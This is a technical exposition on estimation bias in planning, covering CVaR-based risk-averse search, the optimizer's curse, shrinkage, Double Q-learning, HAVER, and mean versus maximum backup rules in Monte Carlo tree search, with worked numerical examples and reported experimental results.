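*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) extends nested search to agents that can't observe the full state. Its error bound, which shows how nesting increases the number of rollouts needed, contains a factor that sums powers of 1/τ over the remaining steps. With five steps left, this factor is 15 for a planner that uses the mean (τ = 1) and 12,345 for one that uses the worst 10% (τ = 0.1). Actual errors may be far smaller than this worst-case bound, but combining a long horizon with a small tail makes accurate estimates harder.

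Zhang and colleagues apply the tail average only to a separate cost. Their search maximises the expected return subject to a limit on that tail average. Each action's score includes a penalty based on its estimated tail cost, and the search raises the penalty whenever the estimate exceeds the remaining budget. This suits tasks where some harms shouldn't trade off freely against reward.

### Bad luck and shared error

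All of these scores are computed from returns that the model generated, so they inherit its errors. Suppose a faulty model adds 15 points to every return of action 1 in the two-action example, so that action 1's rollouts return 25 or 5. The 0.1 quantile, the tail average and the lowest of a million rollouts are then all 5. Action 2 scores 4, so a planner using any of these cautious scores picks action 1, which is the worse action. Running more rollouts doesn't help, because the same error is in every one.

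So a low quantile over rollouts guards against bad luck but not against an error that all the rollouts share. A tail average, however, offers one kind of protection against a wrong model. Godbout and Durand give an equivalent definition, in which CVaR is the lowest mean that an adversary could produce by multiplying the probability of each outcome by at most 1/τ. At τ = 0.1, the adversary can raise the shortcut's crash probability from 1% to 10%, which gives 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 6 = −4.6, the same score as before. The score therefore allows for crashes being five times as common as the model predicts. But the adversary can't raise a probability of zero, so if the model never generates a crash, the tail average is 6.

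Nishimura and colleagues tested a moderate error of this kind by making pedestrians 25% slower than in training. The collision cost of a planner that used the mean rose from 0.23 to 0.44. With 64 sampled paths, the collision cost was 0.37 for a planner that used the tail average and 0.34 with the biased predictor. With a single path, the costs were 0.46 and 0.34. Caution helped because the predictor already generated slow pedestrians and the car was already avoiding them. The experiment gives little evidence about pedestrians who do something the predictor never generates, such as turning back halfway.

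Zhang and colleagues treat model error separately, by adding to the estimated tail cost a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to a state. This makes sense for visits to the real environment, but simulated visits reduce sampling error without revealing the model's own mistakes. Detecting an error that all the rollouts share requires outside evidence, such as real outcomes or a second model trained separately, and penalties for model uncertainty rely on such evidence. Villaflor and colleagues likewise distinguish their worst-case planning, which handles randomness in the world, from the conservatism of other offline methods, which keeps an agent away from actions its data don't cover.

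### Calibrating step scorers

Quantiles can address estimation error when they describe the spread of the estimate itself. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) applies quantiles this way to *process reward models*, verifiers that score a language model's solution after each step. Users often read this score as the probability that the language model will reach a correct answer from that step. Park and colleagues found that it is usually too high, especially for weaker language models and harder problems.

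They took 500 problems from a mathematics training set, had language models write solutions, and sampled further completions from each intermediate step. The fraction of correct completions gives an estimate *p* of the true success probability. They then retrained the last layer of the verifier to predict several quantiles of *p*. For level β and prediction *r*, the training loss is

$$\beta\,\max(0,\,p-r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\,r-p)$$

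At β = 0.1, the loss weights an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, so the best prediction is a value that *p* falls below a tenth of the time. Because *p* comes from checked answers, this quantile reflects the verifier's past errors, unlike a quantile of the verifier's own scores.

Park and colleagues use the low quantile to decide how many answers to sample. Getting at least one correct answer with probability *C* takes about log(1 − *C*) / log(1 − *p*) samples. For *C* = 0.99, that means 7 samples if *p* is 0.5 and 44 if *p* is 0.1. If the verifier estimated *p* as 0.5 when it was actually 0.1, the program would stop at 7 samples and get a correct answer only 52% of the time.

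In tests, the raw scores were so high that the rule sampled about one answer per problem. On the MATH500 benchmark, the smallest language model then solved 23% of problems, compared with 48% using the full 64 samples. With the calibrated 10% quantile, it solved 46% using 64% of the samples. Savings were larger for stronger models, but on problems from the harder AIME competition, the rule used over 90% of the full budget for every model. The original verifier still picked the final answer, since ranking answers requires only that their scores be in the right order, and calibration matters only for setting the budget.

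In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) point out two weaknesses in the older method. Its quantile levels are fixed at training time, and its predictions can cross, so that the predicted 90% quantile is below the 80% one. Their replacement learns the whole quantile curve at once and forces it to rise. They also varied the quantile level that sets the sampling budget, where a higher level means a more optimistic estimate and fewer samples. On AIME, with one of the language models, accuracy dropped sharply above the 0.8 level under the older method but declined more gently under the new one.

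## Estimation error: why the highest estimate is too high

A score can be too high even when nothing in the world is random. Suppose every action has one fixed outcome, but the planner has only an estimate of its value. Each estimate may be too high or too low, but it is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average. The highest estimate will still be too high on average, because an action is more likely to rank first when its estimate is too high.

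The proof is short. Let μ₁, …, μₙ be the true values and X₁, …, Xₙ the estimates. The highest estimate is at least as large as any particular one, so for every action *j*

$$E\bigl[\max_i X_i\bigr] \;\ge\; E[X_j] = \mu_j$$

If each action's estimate is unbiased, the expected maximum of the estimates is at least the maximum of the true values. The difference is the *maximisation bias*. Van Hasselt (2013) proved in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that this bias is positive if noise can ever give a worse action the highest estimate.

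### How large the bias is

Say *n* actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Actions | Expected highest estimate | √(2 ln *n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

If the noise is twice as large, so is the bias. The last column is an upper limit, which follows from the fact that an exponential of the maximum can't exceed the sum of the exponentials. For any *t* > 0,

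$$e^{\,t\,E[\max X_i]} \;\le\; E\bigl[e^{\,t \max X_i}\bigr] \;\le\; \sum_i E\bigl[e^{\,t X_i}\bigr] = n\,e^{t^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms gives E[max] ≤ (ln *n*)/*t* + *t*/2. The right side is smallest at *t* = √(2 ln *n*), where it equals √(2 ln *n*), so the bias grows slowly with the number of options. A planner that compares a million candidates has a bias of about 4.9, about three times the bias of one that compares ten.

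Van Hasselt simulated 1,000 web advertisements, each with a true click rate of 50% and shown to 100 visitors. Each measured rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The highest measured rate should therefore be about 3.24 × 5 = 16 points too high. In the simulation it was more than 15 points too high.

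Errors with a different distribution can inflate the highest estimate more. Van Hasselt quotes a bound that holds for any error distribution. For *n* estimates with standard deviation 1, it is √(*n* − 1), or 9.95 for 100 actions. The bias reaches this bound if the model's estimate is far too high for one randomly chosen action and slightly too low for the other 99, because the search then always finds the overestimated action.

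### Inflated values and wrong choices

When the noise is equal for all actions, the highest estimate is too high but still the best guide to which action to take. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an overly optimistic value, not a bad decision. The inflated value still matters if the planner passes it up to another node or compares it with something outside the set of actions, such as the cost of acting at all.

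The name comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which studied business decisions. The paper measured disappointment, the amount by which the chosen action's estimate exceeds its true value. This can be larger than the maximisation bias, which compares the same estimate with the true value of the best action. The table shows both for three actions worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, with noise of 1.

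| Δ | Chance of choosing the best action | Maximisation bias | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The 2006 paper reported the figures in the third column as the disappointment, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them to those in the last column. The figures in both columns shrink as the actions' values move apart, but disappointment shrinks more slowly because it includes the loss from choosing the wrong action.

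Unequal noise is more harmful because it biases the choice towards the actions the planner knows least about. Suppose a familiar action is known to be worth 1, and ten unfamiliar actions are each worth 0 but are estimated with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Each unfamiliar estimate stays below 1 with probability 0.841, and all ten do with probability 0.841¹⁰ = 0.18, so the planner picks an unfamiliar action 82% of the time. On average, the highest estimate is 1.59 and the chosen action is worth 0.18.

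The familiar action has the highest estimate less often as the number of unfamiliar actions grows, and only about one time in 180 when there are 30 of them. A planner can therefore get worse as it considers more options, even though none of its estimates is biased.

### Independent noise and repeated mistakes

Whether more rollouts help depends on where the noise comes from. If it comes from random choices made separately in each rollout, averaging *m* rollouts divides its standard deviation by √*m*. With 16 rollouts per action, the standard deviation falls to 0.25, and an unfamiliar action wins only about 3 times in 10,000.

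But the noise may instead be the model's own mistake about an action, such as a wall that it has failed to learn, and averaging leaves that in place. If the mistakes have standard deviation *b* across actions and the independent noise has standard deviation *s*, the standard deviation of the averaged score is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + s^2/m}$$

The next table applies this to the familiar action and its ten rivals, with a total noise of 1 at one rollout.

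| Rollouts per action | Independent noise only | Half the variance from repeated mistakes | Repeated mistakes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 4 | 21% | 66% | 82% |
| 16 | 0.03% | 59% | 82% |
| No limit | 0% | 56% | 82% |

Each entry is the chance that the planner picks a worthless action. In the middle column, unlimited computation only brings that chance down to 56%. The rollouts will also agree closely, so a planner that estimates its uncertainty from their spread will assign high confidence to the wrong answer.

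A mistake that affects every *action* equally is much less harmful. If the model adds 5 points to everything, the ranking stays the same. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good alternatives whose estimates are each equally likely to be high or low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75% of the time, so the chosen one is too high on average. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is high only half the time and is right on average. If the noise is normal and has correlation ρ between actions, the bias in the first table is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

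When a planner compares actions, it matters whether the model's errors differ between them. Two slides from the same 2048 board share most of their future, so many of the errors will cancel. Fewer will cancel when one plan resembles the model's training data and the other doesn't, because the two plans share much less.

### Thrun and Schwartz on learned values

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this bias as a reason why learning with neural networks often failed. They studied *Q-learning*, which stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return from taking action *a* in state *s*. After the action earns a reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, the program moves the estimate towards

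$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The maximum is over estimates, so it is too high on average, and the update copies the excess into the estimate for the earlier state. Thrun and Schwartz assumed noise spread evenly between −ε and ε. The highest of *n* such errors lies on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way along the interval, so for *n* equally good actions the expected excess before discounting is

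$$-\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon\,\frac{n}{n+1} = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With five actions, the maximum bias is two thirds of ε. They expected the bias to be near this maximum in navigation, where several movements are often about equally good, and smaller in games with few good moves.

Thrun and Schwartz then asked when the bias would ruin the policy. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, so that, with discounting, the true values should rise at each step towards it. Far from the goal, neighbouring values differ very little, and a small overestimate can reverse their order. In a worst case where the program has learned every value correctly except the first, a 60-step path with five actions available at each step requires ε below 0.0094, less than 1% of the goal's reward. If ε is larger, they expect learning to fail whatever the discount factor.

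Their experiments with a simulated robot fit this account. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. At a discount factor of 0.98, learning failed completely even with the best of the six approximators they tried. One of the less successful networks often produced values 10 or more above their targets, although no return could exceed 1.

More training won't necessarily remove the error. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) note that an approximator with limited memory, such as a neural network of fixed size, is likely to keep some residual error no matter how many examples it sees. Deep Q-learning, a later method, sometimes overestimates substantially even in deterministic video games, and *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in many reinforcement learning algorithms.

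### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value instead of taking it at face value. The planner starts with a *prior*, a distribution of the values it expects before looking at the estimates, and uses Bayes' rule to combine the two. If the prior is normal with mean *m₀* and standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the corrected score for an estimate *x* is

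$$m_0 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - m_0)$$

This is called *shrinkage* because it pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, and pulls noisier ones further. If all actions have the same prior and equal noise, their ranking stays the same and only the reported values change. If the noise is unequal, a different action can rank first. For example, with a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of 3 with noise of standard deviation 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with noise of standard deviation 0.5 shrinks to 1.6 and now ranks higher.

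Shrinkage removes the expected disappointment if the prior and the noise level are correct. Each action's corrected score is then its average true value given all the estimates. The planner chooses using only those estimates, so its choice adds no information that could lower the average.

In the example with the familiar action, giving the unfamiliar ones a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 halves their scores. An unfamiliar action now needs an estimate above 2 to beat the familiar one, so the planner chooses wrongly 21% of the time instead of 82%. This prior is still too wide, since all ten unfamiliar actions are worth 0. A standard deviation of 0.5 would divide their scores by five and make a wrong choice almost impossible, but it would also make the planner very slow to choose an unfamiliar action that really was worth 2.

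Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, raises the difficulty of where the distributions come from. An unsuitable prior can leave much of the bias in place. Van Hasselt takes two coins that each land heads half the time, flips each twice, and starts from a prior that treats every chance of heads as equally likely. The Bayesian estimate of the better coin's chance of heads averages 0.658. (He gives 0.656 for the plain maximum, but counting the cases gives 0.6875, so the Bayesian estimate helps a little.) The estimate is still too high because this prior puts the better coin's expected chance of heads at 2/3 before any flips.

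The noise level σ can also be wrong. A planner that computes σ from the spread of its rollouts leaves out the errors they all share. As the number of rollouts grows, this σ goes to zero, so the shrinkage disappears and the shared error is left uncorrected. The correct σ² is *b*² + *s*²/*m*, where *s* is the standard deviation across rollouts, *m* is the number of rollouts, and *b* is the typical size of the shared error, estimated from real outcomes.

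### Choosing with one set of estimates, valuing with another

van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, proposed a correction that needs no prior. The *double estimator* splits the samples into two sets, A and B, and computes an estimate for every action from each. It uses A to choose an action and B to value it. The errors in B are independent of the choice, so an action that won by luck in A gets no advantage in B. The expected result is

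$$\sum_j P(\text{A selects } j)\;\mu_j \;\le\; \max_j \mu_j$$

An average of the true values can't exceed the largest of them, so the double estimator never overestimates on average. Its average is too low if A sometimes selects a worse action. If all the actions are equally good, its average is exactly right, although the plain maximum does badly in that case.

For the familiar action and its ten rivals, the double estimator corrects the value but not the choice. Suppose A and B each have noise of 1. A still selects a worthless action 82% of the time. B then values that action at 0 on average, so the reported value averages 0.18. This matches what the planner will get on average, but it could have got 1 by choosing the familiar action. If splitting the samples raises the noise in A to 1.41, A selects a worthless action 94% of the time.

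Double Q-learning keeps two tables of values. To update one table, it finds the action with the highest value in that table, but uses the other table's estimate of that action's value. van Hasselt tested it on roulette, with 170 one-dollar bets and the option to walk away for $0. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates with a discount factor of 0.95, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule for the update size reduced this to about $9.60. Double Q-learning converged much faster and showed no significant underestimation.

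Unlike the deliberate optimism of UCB1, Q-learning's overestimates persisted through 100,000 trials, and they were higher than any realistic optimistic guess.

On a small grid with random rewards, Double Q-learning found clearly better policies than Q-learning, although after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was not much more accurate than Q-learning's. Inaccurate values do little harm if they still rank the actions correctly.

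But underestimation can be the larger error. In a later simulation, van Hasselt gave 30 advertisements true click rates spread evenly between 2% and 5%. The plain maximum was the most accurate estimator he tested, and even the least biased version of sample splitting had a larger bias. With 3,000 advertisements and the same total number of visitors, the plain maximum was the least accurate. No estimator is unbiased for all sets of normal distributions, because the true maximum has a sharp corner where two actions are equally good, while the average of any reasonable estimator changes smoothly there.

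Splitting rollouts also doesn't correct an error that both halves share. If one model generates both A and B, and it overrates an action by 3 points, that action is chosen in A and its estimate in B is also 3 points too high. The method needs two models or value functions with separate errors, which usually means training them on different data.

### HAVER

Nguyen, Barrett and Jun (2025), in *HAVER*, judge estimators by their mean squared error, which includes both bias and random variation. Their benchmark is an oracle that is given the best action and averages that action's samples. With *N₁* samples, the oracle's mean squared error is proportional to 1/*N₁*.

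They prove that the squared error of the plain maximum is at most of order log(2*K*)/*N*min, for *K* actions of which the least sampled has *N*min samples. An example shows why the bound depends on the least-sampled action. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and one has 10,000 samples while the other has 10, each with noise of 1. The oracle can use the first action's estimate, with a squared error of 0.0001. The plain maximum has a squared error of 0.05, 500 times as large, because it reports the second action's estimate whenever that is higher. Tree searches and learning agents often produce such uneven counts because they sample promising actions more.

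HAVER, short for "head averaging", works in three steps.

1. It subtracts a margin from each action's average, larger for actions with fewer samples, and takes the action with the highest result as the *pivot*.
2. It collects the actions whose averages are no lower than the pivot's average minus the pivot's margin. It leaves out any whose own margin is more than 1.5 times the pivot's, so a barely sampled action can't get in through noise.
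3. It averages the collected actions, weighted by their numbers of samples.

The first step protects against poorly known actions, and the averaging helps when several actions are about equally good. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, HAVER's squared error is at most of order 1/*N₁*, the same order as the oracle's. If *K\** actions tie for best and each has *N* samples, with *N* large enough to tell them from the rest, the error falls to order 1/(*K\*N*). HAVER then beats the oracle, which uses samples from only one action.

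These bounds leave out constants that matter in a small search. With 11 actions, 16 samples each and noise of 1, the margin in the published algorithm is 5.8, so HAVER would average the familiar action worth 1 with the ten worth 0 and return about 0.09. Each action needs about 830 samples before the margin falls to 1.

HAVER still did well in the paper's experiments. With 50 advertisements it had the lowest squared error of the four estimators tested, and adding more advertisements made it more accurate while the plain maximum got worse. In Q-learning on a grid it earned more reward than the plain maximum and the double estimator, especially when every movement appeared four times in the list of actions. Its value estimates were less accurate early on, probably because the averaging included worse actions. The proofs assume all samples of an action come from one fixed distribution, which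 isn't true while a program is still learning. Nguyen and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### What happens over several levels of a tree

A tree search takes maxima of maxima. Suppose every decision node has ten equally good actions, the world is deterministic, and the only errors are in the leaf values, which have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The value at the root is then the maximum over all the leaves. Trees of depth one, two and three have 10, 100 and 1,000 leaves, so the bias at the root is 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24. The bias grows roughly with the square root of the depth.

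The overestimate grows faster if each step adds its own error, as can happen when a model predicts a reward for every action. Suppose each predicted reward has independent noise with standard deviation 1. A search that followed the most overrated reward at each of *D* steps would collect an average excess of 1.54*D*, and the full search finds at least as much. The upper limit from earlier, applied to 10ᴰ paths whose total errors have standard deviation √*D*, is 2.15*D*. At a depth of five, the root estimate is therefore between 7.7 and 10.7 points too high on average, although each prediction is off by only about 1.

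Discounting limits the total bias. If every level adds a bias *c* and passes on γ times the bias from the level below, the total approaches *c*/(1 − γ) as depth increases, which is 20*c* for a discount factor of 0.95 and 100*c* for 0.99.

Chance nodes reduce the noise but not the bias. *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (Rogard, Gelman and Lu, 2007) describes a study of two methods for teaching mathematics, which aims to predict the national average score when each school district adopts the method that scores better locally. The district is a chance node, and the choice of method is a decision node below it. Suppose the two methods are equally good, students' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and three students per district try each method. The method with the higher local score then appears, on average, 4.9 points better than it is. Averaging over a thousand districts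 gives a very precise national figure that is still 4.9 points too high.

Averaging at chance nodes slows the growth of the bias higher in the tree. In a tree with a chance node of ten equally likely outcomes between two levels of ten actions, the lower maxima each have a bias of 1.54 and a standard deviation of 0.59. Averaging them leaves the bias unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to 0.19. The upper maximum then adds only 1.54 × 0.19 = 0.29, for a total bias of 1.83, compared with 2.51 without the chance node.

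Rogard and colleagues propose two corrections. One simulates new data from the fitted model, measures how far the maximum overshoots in the simulations, and subtracts that amount. The other shrinks each district's results towards the average for all districts, which supplies the prior that Smith and Winkler's remedy needs. Both estimate the noise from the scatter of the data, so neither would detect a test that inflated one method's results in every district.

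## Averaging and maximising in Monte Carlo tree search

The value of a decision node is the value of its best action, but a search has only noisy estimates of action values. If it passes the highest estimate up the tree, the result is too high on average because of maximisation bias. Most tree searches instead pass up an average over all visits, which tends to be too low.

### Why the average is too low

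*Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?* (2026) describes the usual bookkeeping. For each action, the program stores the number of visits *N* and the sum of the returns *W*, and the action's value is *W*/*N*. The value of the decision node is the average of its actions' values, weighted by visits. The search has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad, and their returns stay in the sum. If action *a* has true value μₐ and got *nₐ* of the node's *n* visits, the average comes out near

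$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\,\mu_a \;\le\; \max_a \mu_a$$

If 20% of the visits go to an action 5 points worse than the best, the node looks 1 point worse than it is.

Keller and Helmert (2013), in *Trial-Based Heuristic Tree Search for Finite Horizon MDPs*, point out that a single bad trial can distort the average for a long time. Suppose the best action always returns 10, and the search once tries an action that returns −100. The node's average is −1 after ten visits and still only 9 after 110, while the maximum is 10 throughout.

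### Coulom's Go experiment

Coulom measured both errors in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006), using his Go program, Crazy Stone, on a 9×9 board. He took 1,500 random positions from its self-play games and ran 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) simulations from each. Each time the number of simulations doubled, he recorded the program's estimate of the final score and the data needed to compute that estimate under other backup rules.

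The table gives the average error in points, with the root-mean-square error in brackets. "Most visited" is the value of the move with the most simulations, which Coulom calls "robust max". Coulom devised the mixed rule.

| Simulations | Mean | Maximum | Most visited | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.32 (6.44) | +37.00 (41.70) | +35.30 (39.60) | −1.43 (5.29) |
| 512 | −5.84 (7.56) | +12.70 (14.90) | +11.90 (13.90) | −1.70 (4.08) |
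| 2,048 | −3.15 (4.38) | +5.37 (6.72) | +4.91 (6.11) | +0.77 (2.63) |
| 8,192 | −0.62 (2.23) | +1.47 (2.78) | +1.07 (2.42) | +0.32 (1.85) |
| 32,768 | −0.52 (2.15) | +0.10 (2.19) | −0.12 (2.26) | −0.02 (1.93) |
| 65,536 | −0.50 (2.03) | +0.23 (1.83) | +0.01 (1.88) | +0.01 (1.70) |
| 262,144 | −0.58 (1.85) | +0.25 (1.49) | +0.07 (1.51) | −0.02 (1.39) |

The board has only 81 points, so an error of 37 makes the maximum useless in a short search. The maximum's root-mean-square error didn't fall below the mean's until somewhere between 32,768 and 65,536 simulations. Using the most visited move was hardly better at first, probably because 128 simulations spread over dozens of moves leave even that move with few visits.

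The mixed rule has the smallest root-mean-square error in every row, but the comparison favours it. The true values were unknown, so Coulom compared each rule's value after *S* simulations with the mixed rule's value after 2*S*, and he had tuned the mixed rule so that its value changed as little as possible from one doubling to the next. The comparison probably also favours the mean in short searches, where the mixed rule is mostly an average, but neither bias could explain an error of 37 points.

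In its main case, the mixed rule takes the move with the highest value and blends that value with the average over all moves:

$$\frac{n_a\,Q_a + M\,\bar{Q}}{n_a + M}$$

Here *Qₐ* is the move's value, *nₐ* its number of simulations, and *Q̄* the node's average. On a 9×9 board, *M* is 162 until the node has had 1,296 simulations, and one eighth of the node's simulation count after that. While *M* is 162, the average gets 80% of the weight if the best move has had 40 simulations. As the search concentrates on one move, the average's weight falls towards one ninth. If another move has had more simulations than the one with the highest value, the rule uses that move's value in the blend instead, provided it is above the average.

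### A node with twenty visits

A small invented node shows how the rules differ. Its true value is 6, the value of action A.

| Action | Visits | Returns | Average | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | six 8s, six 4s | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | three 6s, three 2s | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 16 and 2 | 9 | 5 |

The mean is (12 × 6 + 6 × 4 + 2 × 9) / 20 = 5.7, which is too low because of the visits to B. The maximum is 9, which is much too high because C had one lucky return. The most visited action, A, gives 6. Coulom's mixed rule uses A instead of C because A has more visits, and gives (12 × 6 + 162 × 5.7) / 174 = 5.72.

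Using the most visited action gives the right answer here because most of the search's visits have already gone to the best action. If C were really worth 9, the maximum would be right and every other rule would take longer to reach 9.

The overestimate of C attracts more visits, which will correct it, but until then the node passes 9 up the tree, and the search may spend its simulations on this branch instead of a better one. Coulom found that backing up the maximum made the search unstable.

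### Maximising over actions, averaging over outcomes

In trees with chance nodes, which Go trees lack, Keller and Helmert's *Max-Monte-Carlo backup* follows the Bellman equation by taking the maximum at decision nodes and averaging at chance nodes. The average weights each outcome by how often the search has sampled it.

Those frequencies depend on luck. On the full 2048 board, sliding left is worth 136 (16 points, then a board worth 100 after a 2 or 300 after the rarer 4), and sliding up is worth 140. If the 4 appears in exactly one of the first four simulations of sliding left, the Max-Monte-Carlo value of that slide is then 16 + 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 300 = 166, and the search prefers it to sliding up.

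Keller and Helmert's second rule, the *partial Bellman backup*, uses the model's probabilities as weights:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \frac{\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')}{\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)}$$

Both sums run over the outcomes already in the tree. Sliding left scores exactly 136 when both tiles are in the tree, but 116 when only the common one is, because the rule treats unseen outcomes as similar to those in the tree. The rule needs a model that provides probabilities as well as samples, and any error in those probabilities directly affects the score.

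Keller and Helmert tested these rules on 80 problems from a 2011 planning competition, with up to two seconds per decision. Scores run from 0 for a minimal policy to 1 for the best result on each problem.

| Search | Average score | Navigation problems only |
|---|---|---|
| UCT (mean) | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| MaxUCT (Max-Monte-Carlo) | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| DP-UCT (partial Bellman) | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| UCT* (partial Bellman, shorter trials) | 0.97 | 0.96 |

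The first two perform equally well on average but have different strengths. MaxUCT did better in a road-crossing task that needs long plans and has a large gap between good and bad choices. It did worse in the Recon task. Keller and Helmert attribute this to poor initial estimates at new nodes, which are carried up the tree by taking the maximum.

DP-UCT's lead over MaxUCT comes entirely from the Navigation problems. On the other seven kinds of problem, both average 0.89. Keller and Helmert attribute the Navigation result to a side benefit of using exact probabilities, which let DP-UCT detect when it has fully solved a node and stop searching there. UCT* ends each trial as soon as it adds a new node, which concentrates the search near the root. This change produced a larger gain than DP-UCT's change to the backup.

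### When good paths are rare

In *On the Analysis of Complex Backup Strategies in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Khandelwal, Liebman and colleagues (2016) looked for the feature of a task that determines which of the two rules works better. Their algorithm, MaxMCTS(λ), backs up λ times the sampled return plus 1 − λ times the highest action value at the node. Setting λ to 1 gives the mean, and setting it to 0 gives Max-Monte-Carlo.

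The first test used a 9×9 grid where each step subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal adds 100, and a move goes the intended way 92.5% of the time. A later version added trap cells that end the episode with no reward.

| Traps | λ = 1 (mean) | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0 (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 85.1 | 79.8 |
| 9 | −1.3 | 62.2 | 67.0 |
| 18 | −2.2 | 10.1 | 15.8 |

The mean does best when there are no traps and many routes lead to the goal. With traps, few simulated routes reach the goal, and the failures around them outweigh the successes in the average.

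The collapse at three traps overstates the problem for an ordinary tree search. Khandelwal and colleagues gave every action the same number of simulations, so the average measured how well a nearly random walker would do. UCB1 would have moved visits away from the failing actions. But better selection doesn't always improve the mean's score. It made no difference in a competition problem about scheduling lifts, where switching from the mean to the maximum under equal visits improved the score from −110 to −84. The best value of λ beat the mean significantly in four of 12 such problems.

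*DeepSearch* (2025) uses a more optimistic rule to search over a language model's solutions, where correct ones can also be rare. When a node with a negative score first turns out to lie on a correct solution, the program replaces that score with a positive one, and later failures below the node no longer lower it. This makes sense where the tree has no chance nodes and the program can keep the successful path. But if the checker accepts a wrong solution, the nodes on that path keep the credit no matter how many later attempts fail.

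### Leaving out noisy actions

*Confidence Backup Updates for Aggregating MDP State Values in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Bnaya, Palombo et al., 2015) takes the maximum over only those actions that look reliable. An action qualifies if its value is above the node's average and its returns vary less than the node's returns as a whole. If no action qualifies, the rule uses the mean, which happened in 10% to 30% of backups in the paper's experiments.

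In the node with twenty visits, the returns have a sample variance of 11.1. C's two returns have a variance of 98, so the rule excludes C. A has a variance of 4.4 and an average above 5.7, so the node's value is 6. But if C had returned 10 and 8, its variance would be 2, and the rule would include C and set the node's value to 9. Two lucky returns can therefore pass the variance test just because they are close together. An action with a single visit is a bigger problem, because the rule sets its variance to zero.

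This may be why the rule had no advantage in short searches. Bnaya and colleagues tested it on a task where a sailing boat crosses a 10×10 grid in changing winds. They added random errors of up to a chosen percentage to the simulated returns. With errors of up to 50%, the mean and the maximum were more accurate. At 70% and above, the confidence rule was the most accurate, given enough simulations. The added errors were independent and averaged zero, so the results don't apply to a learned model that makes the same mistake on every visit.

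### The power mean

Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, proposed a rule with a single setting, the exponent *p*, that moves it smoothly between the mean and the maximum:

$$V(s) = \left( \sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\, Q(s,a)^p \right)^{1/p}$$

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As *p* grows, the larger values dominate the sum and the result approaches the maximum. Chance nodes still use the ordinary mean. For the node with twenty visits and *p* = 2, the mean of the squared values is (12 × 36 + 6 × 16 + 2 × 81) / 20 = 34.5, and its square root is 5.87.

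| *p* | Value of the node | C's share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.70 | 16% |
| 2 | 5.87 | 23% |
| 4 | 6.23 | 43% |
| 10 | 7.22 | 91% |
| No limit | 9.00 | 100% |

Unlike the maximum, the power mean weights values by visit count, so a high value from two visits counts for less than the same value from twelve. It works only for values that aren't negative, and adding a constant to every value changes how optimistic it is. If every return in the example were 100 points higher, the rule with *p* = 2 would give 105.71, which is almost exactly the mean. Shifting the rewards up to avoid negative numbers therefore makes the rule less optimistic. A value of *p* that works on one task also may not suit another.

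Dam and colleagues tested the rule on FrozenLake, an 8×8 grid where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time, and on PocMan, a version of Pac-Man where the player sees only nearby cells.

| Backup | FrozenLake, 16,384 simulations | FrozenLake, 262,144 | PocMan, 1,024 | PocMan, 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23% | 69% | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Power mean | 32% | 81% | 29.1 | 53.3 |
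| Maximum | 36% | 69% | 14.8 | 15.0 |

The FrozenLake figures are success rates and the PocMan figures are scores. The best exponent *p* was 2.2 in FrozenLake and 10 in PocMan. Dam and colleagues found each value by raising *p* until performance started to fall, so the power mean had an extra setting fitted to each task. In PocMan, the maximum scored less than half as much as the mean, and its score didn't improve with 64 times as many simulations.

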